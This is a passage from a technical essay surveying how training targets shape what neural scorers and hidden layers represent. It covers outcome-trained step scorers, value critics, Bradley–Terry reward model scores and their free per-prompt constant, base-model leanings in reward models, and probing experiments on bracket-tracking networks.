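It would be tempting to conclude that final answers can only teach a scorer about final answers. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, provide a counterexample. They discarded Math-Shepherd's step labels and kept only whether each solution's final answer was correct. Their scorer outputs, after every step $t$, a probability $p_t$ that the solution already contains an error. A formula then pools these outputs into a single prediction that the final answer is wrong:

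$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how much more weight higher error probabilities get. This builds in the assumption that a solution fails exactly when at least one step is wrong. The resulting scorer reached an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for one trained from the same base model on sampled-outcome labels for Math-Shepherd's steps.

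Both scorers ultimately learned from final answers, but their step outputs entered the loss differently. Jia and colleagues also tried using the highest $p_t$ alone as the prediction, and the scorer then gave a meaningful output only after the last step and a trivial value everywhere else. The last output is based on the whole solution, so it can predict the outcome without the others.

Like the rent network's hidden units, the step outputs have no targets of their own, so the modest form of the thesis covers only the pooled prediction. The result has two limitations. Jia and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using part of ProcessBench, so their method did use a little step-level information, and their assumption fails whenever faulty reasoning reaches a right answer.

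### When a critic misses the error

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic, another name for a value head, on final outcomes in maths. Its estimate fell when the language model ran into a contradiction or resorted to guessing, but not at the earlier step where the underlying error occurred. They attribute this to the training target, which is final success rather than the correctness of the current step. The published evidence is thin, consisting of two sample solutions and preliminary experiments without figures. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) includes a similar case, in which a scorer trained to rank steps by their value can still give high scores after a fatal error.

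The explanation seems incomplete. An error that ruins a solution immediately lowers the chance of success, so an accurate forecast should drop too. It should hold steady only if the policy is likely to recover or was going to fail anyway.

Wang, Li and colleagues checked this by sampling continuations. One of the language model's solutions contains the false claim "The only solution is x=0". The sampled success rate fell by 0.992 across that claim, while the critic's estimate of it rose by 0.036. Wang and colleagues also compared the direction of the critic's changes with the direction of the sampled changes. The two agreed 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance.

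A flat score at a wrong step may therefore be either a correct forecast that the policy will recover or a bad forecast. We can find out which by sampling continuations from just before and just after the step.

### Same target, different accuracy

Wang and colleagues suspected that the form of the critic was part of the problem. A standard critic estimates the value at each position separately. But when a policy adds a token $a$, Bayes' rule says how the true value must change:

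$$\log\frac{V_{\text{new}}}{1-V_{\text{new}}} = \log\frac{V_{\text{old}}}{1-V_{\text{old}}} + \log\frac{\Pr(a \mid \text{success})}{\Pr(a \mid \text{failure})}$$

If the old value is 0.5 and the token is three times as common in successful attempts as in failed ones, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, and the new value is 0.75. Wang and colleagues built a critic that outputs one number per position, adds it to a running total and converts the total to a probability.

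They then held the policy fixed and trained critics of both forms on the same final outcomes with the same log loss. The standard critic got the direction of change right 50.7% of the time, and the cumulative one 52.7%. For changes that stood out more clearly from the sampling noise, the figures were 51.1% and 53.9%. The gains are small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. Still, a critic's form seems to affect how close it gets to the ideal output, which is the same for both. This fits the modest thesis, which assumes that training succeeds.

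Shan and colleagues argue that some critics can't learn to compute the right values, however long we train them. A standard critic produces its estimate in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Theorists have constructed decision problems whose values are as hard to compute as any problem solvable in polynomial time. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a single pass through a transformer can only perform a class of shallow, highly parallel computations, and most researchers believe that this class leaves out some problems solvable in polynomial time. If so, no choice of weights would give the right values for all the constructed problems. Writing out intermediate reasoning gives a transformer more sequential computation and removes this particular limit.

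Shan and colleagues trained critics to fit the value function of one fixed policy. Standard critics had about the same error at every size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, and their results varied sharply between random seeds. Critics that wrote out their reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10 had lower errors at every size, and larger ones did better. They picked the most promising of eight next steps 33% of the time, compared with 20% for a standard critic.

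The theorem concerns specially constructed problems, so it doesn't prove that a single pass can't compute the values of ordinary maths solutions. The standard critics might have failed because they were hard to train. The cumulative critic improved on the standard form without any written reasoning, which offers some support for this explanation.

### Reading a critic as confidence

If a critic predicts whether its own policy will succeed, we could use it to decide when to trust an answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) trained language models with a value head to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The predictions partly generalized to new kinds of task, but were less well calibrated on them.

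Wu, Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with their critic. They treated its value at the last token as its confidence in the finished answer. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, its calibration error was 0.061, the lowest of the 15 systems they compared. GPT-5, which they asked to state its confidence in words, had an error of 0.160. So a type of critic that can't locate an error halfway through a solution may still be quite good at judging the result.

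The critic had trained only on maths, and it did much worse on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The policy answered 3% of the questions correctly, and the critic's calibration error was 0.665, which suggests that it typically gave an answer a roughly 70% chance of being right. Its scores were still somewhat useful for ranking, since a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one about 73% of the time.

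The reward also determines what this confidence measures. A reward that only marks answers right or wrong does not train the critic to distinguish a near miss from an answer that is far off. For tasks with numerical answers, *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) describes a reward based on the error of the final estimate, so that the critic's value predicts how close the estimate will be.

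## What does a reward model's score mean?

A reward model usually learns from records of which of two responses a person chose, so its loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. This training never compares an individual score with a target, so we can't tell from a score of 2 alone how good a response is. A value head's estimate does have its own target, as do most step scores.

### From choices to score differences

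Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every option a positive strength and assumes that people choose between two options in proportion to their strengths. An option with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. A reward model's score is the logarithm of this strength. If two responses to the same prompt have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that a person chooses response 1 is

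$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

The loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is small when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one. Suppose a share $p$ of raters would choose response 1, and let $d = r_1 - r_2$. The pairwise loss is log loss on a yes-or-no choice, with $\sigma(d)$ as the predicted probability, so the $d$ that minimizes the average loss is again the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Response 1 should therefore score about one point more than response 2 if 73% of raters prefer it, and about two points more if 88% do.

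Now add a constant $c(x)$ to the score of every response to the prompt $x$:

$$(r_1 + c(x)) - (r_2 + c(x)) = r_1 - r_2$$

Scores of 2 and 1 predict a 73% preference for the first response, and so do scores of 102 and 101, because adding the same constant to both scores leaves their difference unchanged. The constant can be different for every prompt, since both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt. The modest form of the thesis therefore applies to the difference between two scores for the same prompt, but not to the scores themselves.

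If a joke scores 5 and an explanation of tax law scores 2, we can't conclude that raters would like the joke more. A negative score doesn't necessarily mean the response is bad. A developer who keeps every response that scores above 5 may end up selecting for certain prompts rather than for good responses. A trained network may well add similar constants to the scores for similar prompts, but the loss doesn't require it to.

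The most common uses of reward models avoid this problem. Picking the best of several responses to one prompt only requires comparing their scores. In reinforcement learning, engineers usually reward a language model for high scores and penalize it for moving away from its original behaviour. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal result, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $\beta$ controls how much the reward counts. Adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies this product by the same factor for every response to the prompt, which cancels when we rescale the probabilities to sum to one.

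Even the size of a difference may not accurately reflect the strength of a preference. If a data set contains one judgment for each pair, then $p$ is 1 for every chosen response, and the ideal difference is infinite. A network flexible enough to fit every judgment would keep widening the gaps as long as training continued. In practice, conflicting judgments on similar pairs and early stopping limit the gaps. We'd have to check against new choices whether a gap of 4 corresponds to a 98% preference.

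Scales also differ between reward models. *reward-lens* (2026) reports that the average score gap between the two responses in a test pair was 4 to 10 points for a reward model from the company Skywork, depending on the kind of pair, and 0.02 to 0.10 for one called ArmoRM. ArmoRM's scores are weighted combinations of predicted ratings, so there is no reason to read their differences as log odds. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.10 would mean only a 52% preference, yet *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which introduced ArmoRM, reports that the model achieved the best results of its time on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

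Giving each response a single number also rules out some patterns of preference. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, scores that match these rates must predict that 88% prefer A to C. But 73% might instead prefer C to A, for example because raters compare A with B on accuracy and C with A on style. The best-fitting scores for this cycle are all equal, which predicts a 50% preference in each pair. More data wouldn't help, because single scores can't represent the cycle even though the training target contains it.

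### What moved the raters

In an example from *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a reward model scores two answers about what mitochondria do. The first briefly and correctly calls them the powerhouses of the cell and scores 1.23. The second is long, describes the wrong function and scores −0.92. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 2.15 means a 90% chance that a rater would choose the first answer. We can't tell from the gap whether the rater would choose it because it is correct or because it is short.

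A reward model is trained to predict which response a rater chose, whatever the reason, so training doesn't teach it to separate accuracy from other qualities that sway raters. Graders who accept fluent wrong answers create the same problem. If length sways raters more than accuracy does, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will rank a long, inaccurate response above a short, accurate one. A confident or friendly tone can have the same effect.

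Averaging over raters can also hide their preferences. If half of them choose the longer response 90% of the time and the other half choose the shorter one 90% of the time, the ideal difference between the two scores is zero, as it would be if nobody could tell the responses apart. The rater can also be a language model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained some of the reward models in *RewardBench 2* on 270,000 choices made by GPT-4o, so at best those models' scores predict which response GPT-4o would choose.

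Huo and colleagues trained probes on reward models' final activations to find out which qualities the models capture. The probes predicted labels for six qualities, including correctness and verbosity. For the reward model in the mitochondria example, probe accuracy was 74.5% for correctness and 81.2% for verbosity, compared with 62.5% and 72.0% for a similar language model without reward training. Accuracy was higher for both qualities, so we can't tell from these results which one produced the gap of 2.15. The accuracies may not even reflect much learning, because probes on a quite different reward model also scored exactly 74.5% for correctness, and probes on five reward models scored exactly 90.9% for complexity. We would expect such matches if the probes mostly guessed the most common label.

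Another approach is to score every possible one-token answer to a prompt. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten leading reward models, using the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens in their vocabularies, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. Because every reply answers the same prompt, the unknown constant cancels when one model's scores are compared with each other.

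One small Gemma model gave variants of "love" scores above 4. It gave "killers" −9.31 and "pathologist" −9.25, near the bottom, among slurs and words for violent crimes. Taken literally, the formula implies that raters would choose "love" over "pathologist" with odds of roughly 800,000 to 1, which no realistic set of human choices could establish. One-word replies are probably rare in preference data, so the training target constrains their scores only weakly.

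The study also found that reward models trained for similar purposes ranked tokens quite differently. Several models gave low scores to words for groups such as Black people and Jews, which Christian, Kirk and colleagues suggest may be a side effect of training against harmful responses. This is plausible, because if most training responses that mention a group are abusive, a model can fit the raters' choices by penalizing the mention itself. The reward models also overvalued common tokens, which is harder to trace to the raters. This may come from their earlier training, since all of them started as models that predict text, a task in which token frequency matters a great deal.

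### What the base model contributes

Two of the ten reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". The prompt constant can't explain this difference, since it raises or lowers the scores of both words by the same amount.

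Christian, Thompson and colleagues investigated the difference using word lists from psychology. One list covers agency, or the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "freedom" and "success". The other covers communion, or relationships with other people, with words such as "love" and "family". They gave the same ten reward models 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing ever and half for the worst. On the "best" prompts, Llama models ranked agency words higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the "worst" prompts. The groups differed by about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

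These reward models differed in many ways, so the team trained its own from a Llama model with three billion weights and a Gemma model with two billion, using identical preference data, loss and training settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed during the first third of training. It then stopped narrowing before it had closed, although training continued on the same 77,000 preference pairs. The Gemma model's scores for words like "choice" had risen, as had the Llama model's scores for words like "families".

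The team also tried a different collection of preferences, which made little difference. Using more data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but in runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, it took roughly 100,000 to largely remove it. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even more towards communion than those built on Gemma, and 100,000 pairs didn't bring them into line with either Llama or Gemma. Two published reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs, but their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its leanings.

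The leaning was there before any preference training. In the original language models, Llama gave agency words relatively high probabilities and Gemma did the same for communion words. We can even treat the difference between the two as a reward model. If $\pi_G$ and $\pi_L$ are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give a reply, then

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_L(y \mid x)}{\pi_G(y \mid x)}$$

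is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Very unlikely tokens can dominate this ratio, so Christian, Thompson and colleagues weighted each token by its average probability under the two models. Of some 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" came first and "Love" came second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that they tested.

These results don't refute the modest form of the thesis, which assumes enough varied data and successful training. More data narrowed the gap, as we would expect if both reward models were slowly approaching the same ideal. The experiments also trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save computing power, and training all the weights might remove more of the original leaning. But the results do show that the assumption can fail with 77,000 pairs, about the size of a well-known public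 data set.

Llama and Gemma also differ in size, architecture and pretraining data. Malik and colleagues compare models with the same architecture. They trained reward models on the same combined preference data, starting from different language models. In the table, the first three starting models share one architecture, and the two Qwen models share another. Tulu is a family of chat models built from the Llama base model. Each test item includes several responses, and the reward model must score the correct ones highest. "Ties" covers questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where a good reward model should rank all the right answers above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one right answer.

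| Starting model | Maths | Safety | Ties | Average of six areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, base | 61.2 | 82.7 | 54.1 | 64.9 |
| Llama 8B, Tulu | 57.9 | 89.8 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Llama 8B, Instruct | 61.7 | 89.6 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 7B, base | 68.3 | 83.1 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Instruct | 71.6 | 79.8 | 87.6 | 73.3 |

Changing the starting weights while keeping the data and architecture constant moved the average by eight points. The small Qwen Instruct reward model was better at maths than reward models built on Llama models ten times its size, and Qwen's own chat models are also strong at maths. Each row gives the best run from a search over training settings, so differences of a point or two may not be meaningful, but the larger ones probably are.

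Malik and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour text by the language model they were built from. They collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and had groups of reward models rank them. They compared ranks because reward models score on different scales. For each language model, they checked whether reward models built from it ranked its text higher than other reward models did, so differences in writing quality between the language models don't affect the result. Reward models did rank text by their own starting model slightly higher, even when Malik and colleagues separated them by training data. The training data also affected the rankings, since reward models trained on the Tulu preference data ranked Tulu's text higher than those trained on Skywork's data did.

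The model that a reward model is built from can also affect how useful its scores are. When Malik and colleagues used reward models to train a Tulu policy by reinforcement learning, those built from other chat models often failed to improve the policy, even if they did very well on the benchmark.

### Two ways to compute a reward

The starting weights can be identical and two reward models can still learn different things. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare two kinds that can share their language model, preference data and loss. An explicit reward model applies a linear layer to the final activation vector $h$. An implicit one has no extra layer, and its score is how much more likely the response has become since training began (here $\beta$ is simply a fixed scaling factor):

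$$r_{\text{explicit}} = w \cdot h, \qquad r_{\text{implicit}} = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that expressed agreement, which they marked as chosen, and four that expressed disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly.

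In the training data, "expresses agreement" and "uses one of these four wordings" separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones equally well, so the target doesn't favour either property. The explicit and implicit models differed only in how they turned the language model's computations into a score, but the explicit models ended up tracking something close to agreement and the implicit models tracked the wording.

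Razin and colleagues explain the difference by following a single training update, assuming for simplicity that the activations stay fixed. In an explicit model, the update raises the score of any response whose final vector is closer to the chosen response's vector than to the rejected one's. Paraphrases usually have similar vectors, so their scores usually rise too. In an implicit model, the update makes particular tokens more likely. Because probabilities must sum to one, if "yes" and "sure" are both likely at the same point, making "yes" more likely can make "sure" less likely, which lowers its reward.

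For one-token responses, they prove that an implicit reward model learns nothing about how to rank tokens it hasn't seen. The update changes the output weights of only the chosen and rejected tokens, so the rewards of any two unseen tokens stay equal and accuracy stays at 50%. The experiment used longer responses, and its accuracy of 2% is far below 50%, so training pushed the rewards of the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

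On more realistic data, the results were more mixed. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from six language models, with these average accuracies:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar to training | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
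| Maths | Similar to training | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths in a different style | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | General chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit models did better with new wording, but after training on chat the implicit models did ten points better on maths and code. Sensitivity to tokens doesn't explain this advantage, and Razin and colleagues leave it unexplained. The first row also shows a ten-point gap on the kind of data that both had learned from. The ideal score differences for both kinds of model are the raters' log odds, but with limited data the two kinds ended up at different distances from them.

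An implicit reward model can learn to judge responses without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point in a network exactly once and returning to the start. An implicit model recognized correct routes with 99.3% accuracy but never produced one. This result counts against a common explanation that implicit models are worse judges because they also have to learn to write good responses.

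### Heads called "honesty" and "helpfulness"

A single score combines everything that influenced the raters. One way to separate these influences is to train a different output for each quality. ArmoRM has 19 such outputs, or heads, with names such as honesty, verbosity and safety. They were trained on absolute ratings of single responses rather than on choices between pairs. A small gating network uses the prompt to set each head's weight in the final score.

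Absolute ratings remove the free constant. If raters give a response 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, the helpfulness head should output the equivalent of 4. Under squared loss, its best output is the average rating. We can therefore compare the head's outputs across prompts, at least if raters use the scale the same way for every prompt.

The final score is harder to interpret, because the gating network learns to weight the ratings differently depending on the prompt. Suppose response A gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for honesty, while B gets 0.6 and 0.9. If one prompt leads the network to weight helpfulness at 0.8 and honesty at 0.2, A wins by 0.82 to 0.66. If another prompt leads to weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the same ratings make B win by 0.81 to 0.62.

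The modest form of the thesis implies only that the honesty head estimates ratings somebody collected under the name "honesty", not that it measures honesty. ArmoRM's published list of heads reflects this by labeling each head with the data set its ratings came from. Two of the heads are for helpfulness, each based on a different data set. If raters in the two projects had different instructions, both heads could be accurate and still give the higher helpfulness score to different responses.

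Ratings of different qualities also tend to go together. Raters who like a response may rate it higher on every quality, and a correct answer is usually more helpful than an incorrect one. If every response got the same rating for honesty as for helpfulness, the two heads would have identical targets despite their different names. With real ratings, the honesty head could get most of its accuracy from signs of general quality.

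Checking each head against people's overall preferences won't show whether it measures the quality it is named for. Suppose raters choose the shorter response in 60% of pairs. A head that measured verbosity perfectly would give the chosen response the higher score only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. A "readability" head that actually measured general quality would look excellent. A fairer test would take pairs that differ a lot in one quality and hardly at all in the others, and check whether the matching head separates them better than the other heads do. HelpSteer, the data set behind five of the six qualities in Huo and colleagues' probes, has separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so researchers could build such pairs for those five.

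Honesty would be harder to score because it depends on what the speaker believes. A person who says something false may be mistaken rather than dishonest. Raters who see only a response can judge whether it is accurate, admits uncertainty or sounds sincere, but they can't compare it with what the language model had computed when it wrote the response. A head trained on their ratings can at best estimate how honest a response looks to them.

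## If only the training target changes, do the hidden layers change too?

Even if the training target doesn't fix what each hidden unit does, it might still fix what information a whole layer contains. We can test this by training networks that differ only in their target and comparing what probes can decode from their hidden layers. Yuhang Jiang did this in an appendix to *Refit the Probe*, using small networks that read strings of brackets.

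### The depth of a stack and the bracket on top

At any point in such a string, the brackets that are still open form a stack, with the most recently opened one on top. The stack is two deep after both `([` and `[(`, but the top bracket is square in the first case and round in the second. A network that outputs the depth should give the same answer for both strings, while one that outputs the top bracket should give different answers.

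A network can track the depth by adding one for every opening bracket and subtracting one for every closing bracket, so it doesn't need to remember the shapes of earlier brackets. A network that reports the top bracket must remember them, because closing one bracket puts the one beneath it back on top.

Jiang trained four-layer networks of two architectures, the transformer and Mamba. Mamba updates a running state as it moves along the string instead of looking back at earlier positions through attention. Some networks learned to report the top bracket and others the exact depth, from 0 to 10. A third group learned a two-class version of the depth, to match the number of possible answers in the top-bracket task. Jiang trained four networks of each kind from different random seeds, froze them, and trained probes to predict the top bracket.

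The test positions were closing brackets that exposed a bracket opened at least eight tokens earlier, so neither the current token nor its position gave the answer away. Counts still could. The number of open round brackets is the number of `(` so far minus the number of `)`, and if most of the open brackets are round, the top one is probably round too. A probe that saw only the counts was right 75% of the time. To rule this out, Jiang built a contrast set of strings with the same counts and the same last four tokens but different top brackets. These two strings would qualify:

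- `([()()()()`
- `[(()()()()`

Any rule based only on the counts or the last four tokens scores exactly 50% on the contrast set. The table gives the probes' average accuracy on this set, in percent.

| Training target | Architecture | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top bracket | Transformer | 53.0 | 72.8 | 96.1 | 100.0 |
| Top bracket | Mamba | 57.3 | 63.0 | 80.4 | 100.0 |
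| Exact depth | Transformer | 49.8 | 54.5 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| Exact depth | Mamba | 50.0 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 49.6 |
| Two-class depth | Transformer | 50.0 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 57.2 |
| Two-class depth | Mamba | 53.5 | 52.9 | 54.8 | 52.5 |

The perfect scores at layer 3 are expected because the output depends directly on that layer. Layer 2 has no target of its own, but the gap is still large there: 96.1% and 80.4% for networks trained on the top bracket, compared with 56.0% and 54.8% for those trained on two-class depth. The transformer's 96.1% varied a good deal between seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. A small nonlinear probe did no better than the linear one on the depth-trained transformer, so the low score there isn't just due to the limits of a linear probe.

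All these networks read the same brackets, and changing only the target changed whether a hidden layer kept the shape of a bracket from many tokens back. For small networks trained from scratch, this is good evidence that the target affects the information in a hidden layer as well as the output.

The choice of which positions get labels also seems to affect the hidden layers. Jiang also trained networks to predict which closing bracket could legally come next, which at any given position is the same question as which bracket is on top of the stack. The top-bracket networks had labels only at the test positions, but the new ones had a label wherever the stack wasn't empty. The probe's accuracy at layer 1 of the transformer rose from 72.8% to 98.9%. It was still 98.3% when Jiang kept a random 2% of these labels, so which positions have labels seems to matter more than how many do. Jiang came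 to this explanation after seeing the results and says it needs its own test.

### Pretrained models, coarse labels and seeds

The difference between the targets did not reproduce in models with 1.4 billion weights. The two architectures tested at that size also gave similar results once both models had learned the task. Jiang probed Pythia, a transformer language model, and Mamba for the top bracket when each first reached a fixed accuracy on the task and again at the end of training. All four scores fell between 84% and 87%. In an earlier comparison, the probe had scored near chance on one run of Pythia and 80.8% on one run of Mamba, but those runs had not learned the task equally well.

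A likely reason is that both models had already learned from large amounts of text. Before any training on brackets, a probe could read the top bracket from each model's best layer with about 85% accuracy. Counting alone can give about 75% at such positions, so some of that accuracy may not reflect memory for the top bracket. The small networks started from random weights and had no such information to keep. Jiang limits the claim about targets to the small networks.

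Next-token prediction may well have taught the larger models about brackets, since predicting computer code requires knowing which bracket has to close next. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) study how this target affects information that nobody labelled. For two Pythia models at 19 stages of training, they calculated the directions in which small changes to the activations would most affect the next-token loss. They then measured how much these directions overlapped with those that probes used for 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of named entity, and subtracted the overlap for probes trained on arbitrary labels.

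For 11 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one, the overlap reached its first peak before the probe's score rose most steeply. This fits the idea that the loss acts on a concept's directions first and the concept becomes easier to read afterwards, though the order doesn't prove that one caused the other. For several concepts, the overlap later fell while the concept stayed readable. A loss can therefore leave information in a layer even when it no longer acts on that information as strongly.

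Jiang also tested whether a coarse target removes finer distinctions. Some networks were trained to name which of four types the top bracket was, and others to name only which of two classes it belonged to. Jiang predicted that probes on the coarsely trained networks would identify the exact type at most 30% of the time, where chance is 25%. The probes reached 59% for transformers and 51% for Mamba. Jiang concludes that the coarse target preserved much of the finer distinction.

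This result is weaker than it looks, because a probe that can detect only the coarse class can still be right half the time by always picking the same type within each class. The Mamba score is no better than that, but the transformer score suggests that the network retained some finer information even though the training target didn't require it.

Even with the same target, architecture affected how early in the network information appeared. In the main experiment, the top bracket was easier to read from the transformer's middle layers than from Mamba's. Among networks trained on exact depth, a probe for depth covered 99% of the distance from chance to perfect accuracy on the transformer's first layer and 81% on Mamba's.

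Seeds could make an even larger difference. Jiang trained four GRUs, an older kind of recurrent network, to report whether a string of zeros and ones had so far contained an odd or even number of ones. In all four, a probe could read the answer perfectly from the last layer. In one, a probe could also read it perfectly from the first layer, while in the other three a first-layer probe covered only 21–25% of the distance from chance to perfect accuracy. All four networks had the same architecture, target and training task, so the target can't explain why the answer appeared three layers earlier in one of them.

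Jiang used the nature of three new tasks to predict how early each task's answer would become readable. None of the predictions held for both architectures.

### Adding a target for intermediate states

Engineers can also set training targets for the intermediate steps that lead to a network's answer. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* that this changed the computation that led to the answer. They trained language models with seven billion weights on a puzzle with eight states. Each state consists of a location, which depends only on which moves came before, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. One model learned to give only the final state, while another learned from the same moves and final states but had to write out the state after every move.

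Shih and colleagues used two versions of the puzzle with different rules for updating the bit. In the first, the best probe for the bit's next value was 54% accurate on the original pretrained model, 52% after training on final answers, and 97% after training on running states. In the second, the figures were 75%, 76% and 96%. Training on final answers therefore added almost no information that the probes could detect.

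They then changed part of the activation at the token for the current bit so that it indicated the opposite value, but left the written token alone. The model trained on running states usually calculated the next bit from the changed value, in 80% of cases in one version and 91% in the other. Equally complex edits in random directions had this effect about 2% of the time. If the researchers also changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match. The other two models stayed at chance, although a probe could read the current bit perfectly from that token in all three. (The token is the bit, so this is easy.)

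The model had to write the running states as text, so the modest form of the thesis already covers them as trained outputs. It doesn't cover the internal value at the edited token, which later steps came to depend on. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of training, because the other two models hadn't practised the format of the written states in the test. Still, a second family of models gave similar results.

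The extra target had much less effect in *ORION* (Gokul and Meher, 2026). Gokul and Meher trained small transformers to predict where holes would appear in a sheet of paper after someone folded it several times and punched through it. They added output heads trained to output the state of the sheet after each fold from a shared hidden vector. They expected this to separate tracking the sheet from writing the answer and to make the tracking more compact.

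With the extra target, the number of dimensions needed to account for 90% of the variation in the last layer rose from 19 to 26. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures, from 0 to 1, how closely two networks match in which inputs they represent as similar, and rotating a layer doesn't change it. CKA between networks with and without the extra target was at least 0.90 in every layer, so the extra target seems to have left the representation largely as it was.

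One explanation is that the network already had to learn most of what the extra target required in order to predict the ordinary one. Without the extra heads, it got 97% of the folding problems right at the lengths it had trained on, which is hard to do without tracking the sheet in some form. With the extra heads, though, the hidden vector moved less from one fold to the next, by 0.45 units instead of 1.18, where a unit is the typical spread of the vectors. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so it can miss smaller changes that matter. These measurements also come from a single seed.

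A local target can even fail to make a vector useful for the answer. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, studied a model that answers questions about images. Before answering, the model produces several latent tokens, which are activation vectors fed back into it in place of words. An auxiliary loss pulls each latent token towards a vector for the relevant part of the image, which is meant to make the model use the latent tokens when answering. Zhang, Fang and Liang trained five variants on the same 438,000 questions and answers.

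Across the five variants, a probe on the last latent token predicted the correct answer to 33–42% of 191 multiple-choice questions. Always choosing the most common answer would give 37%, so the probe had learned little or nothing about individual questions. A probe on the activation from which the model produces its answer was 49–69% accurate. Replacing the latent tokens with those from another question changed the model's accuracy by at most 2.6 percentage points (five questions), and accuracy rose in four of the five variants.

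The two variants whose latent tokens best matched their targets also had the lowest accuracy, 57% compared with about 70% for the other three. These two variants also organized their latent tokens in stages, so the result doesn't show that matching the target lowers accuracy. But Zhang and colleagues make a reasonable case that the auxiliary loss affected accuracy by changing weights shared across the whole model, rather than by putting useful content into the tokens.

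The target in this case was a piece of the image, not the answer, so we shouldn't expect the latent tokens to contain the answer. The engineers wrongly assumed that the model would use these tokens, but it still had the whole image as input and could answer without them. In the puzzle with the hidden bit, each written state gave the model a convenient starting point for the next one. The studies differ in many other ways, but this may be why only one produced an intermediate value that the model demonstrably used.

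### What random weights already provide

A hidden layer can contain useful information before any training, because of its architecture alone. Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026), in *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*, measured this with data from two particle detectors. The detectors record particle tracks as sets of points in space, each with an electric charge. A network turned each set into a vector of 512 numbers, and a linear probe classified the event from that vector.

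One architecture was a ResNet, a convolutional network that combines information from neighbouring points. The other was based on PointNet, which applies the same small function to every point separately and keeps the largest value of each entry across all points. Wheeler and colleagues probed both networks with random weights, after training on a simple task from the same detector, and after training on one from the other detector. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent.

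| Probe's task | Always guessing the most common class | Architecture | Random weights | Trained, same detector | Trained, other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type and energy of particle (magnesium) | 54.3 | ResNet | 91.1 | 97.8 | 94.5 |
| | | PointNet | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Number of tracks (oxygen) | 48.2 | ResNet | 60.1 | 70.1 | 69.6 |
| | | PointNet | 80.1 | 83.5 | 82.5 |
| Number of tracks (boron) | 51.7 | ResNet | 52.1 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
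| | | PointNet | 87.2 | 89.9 | 88.9 |

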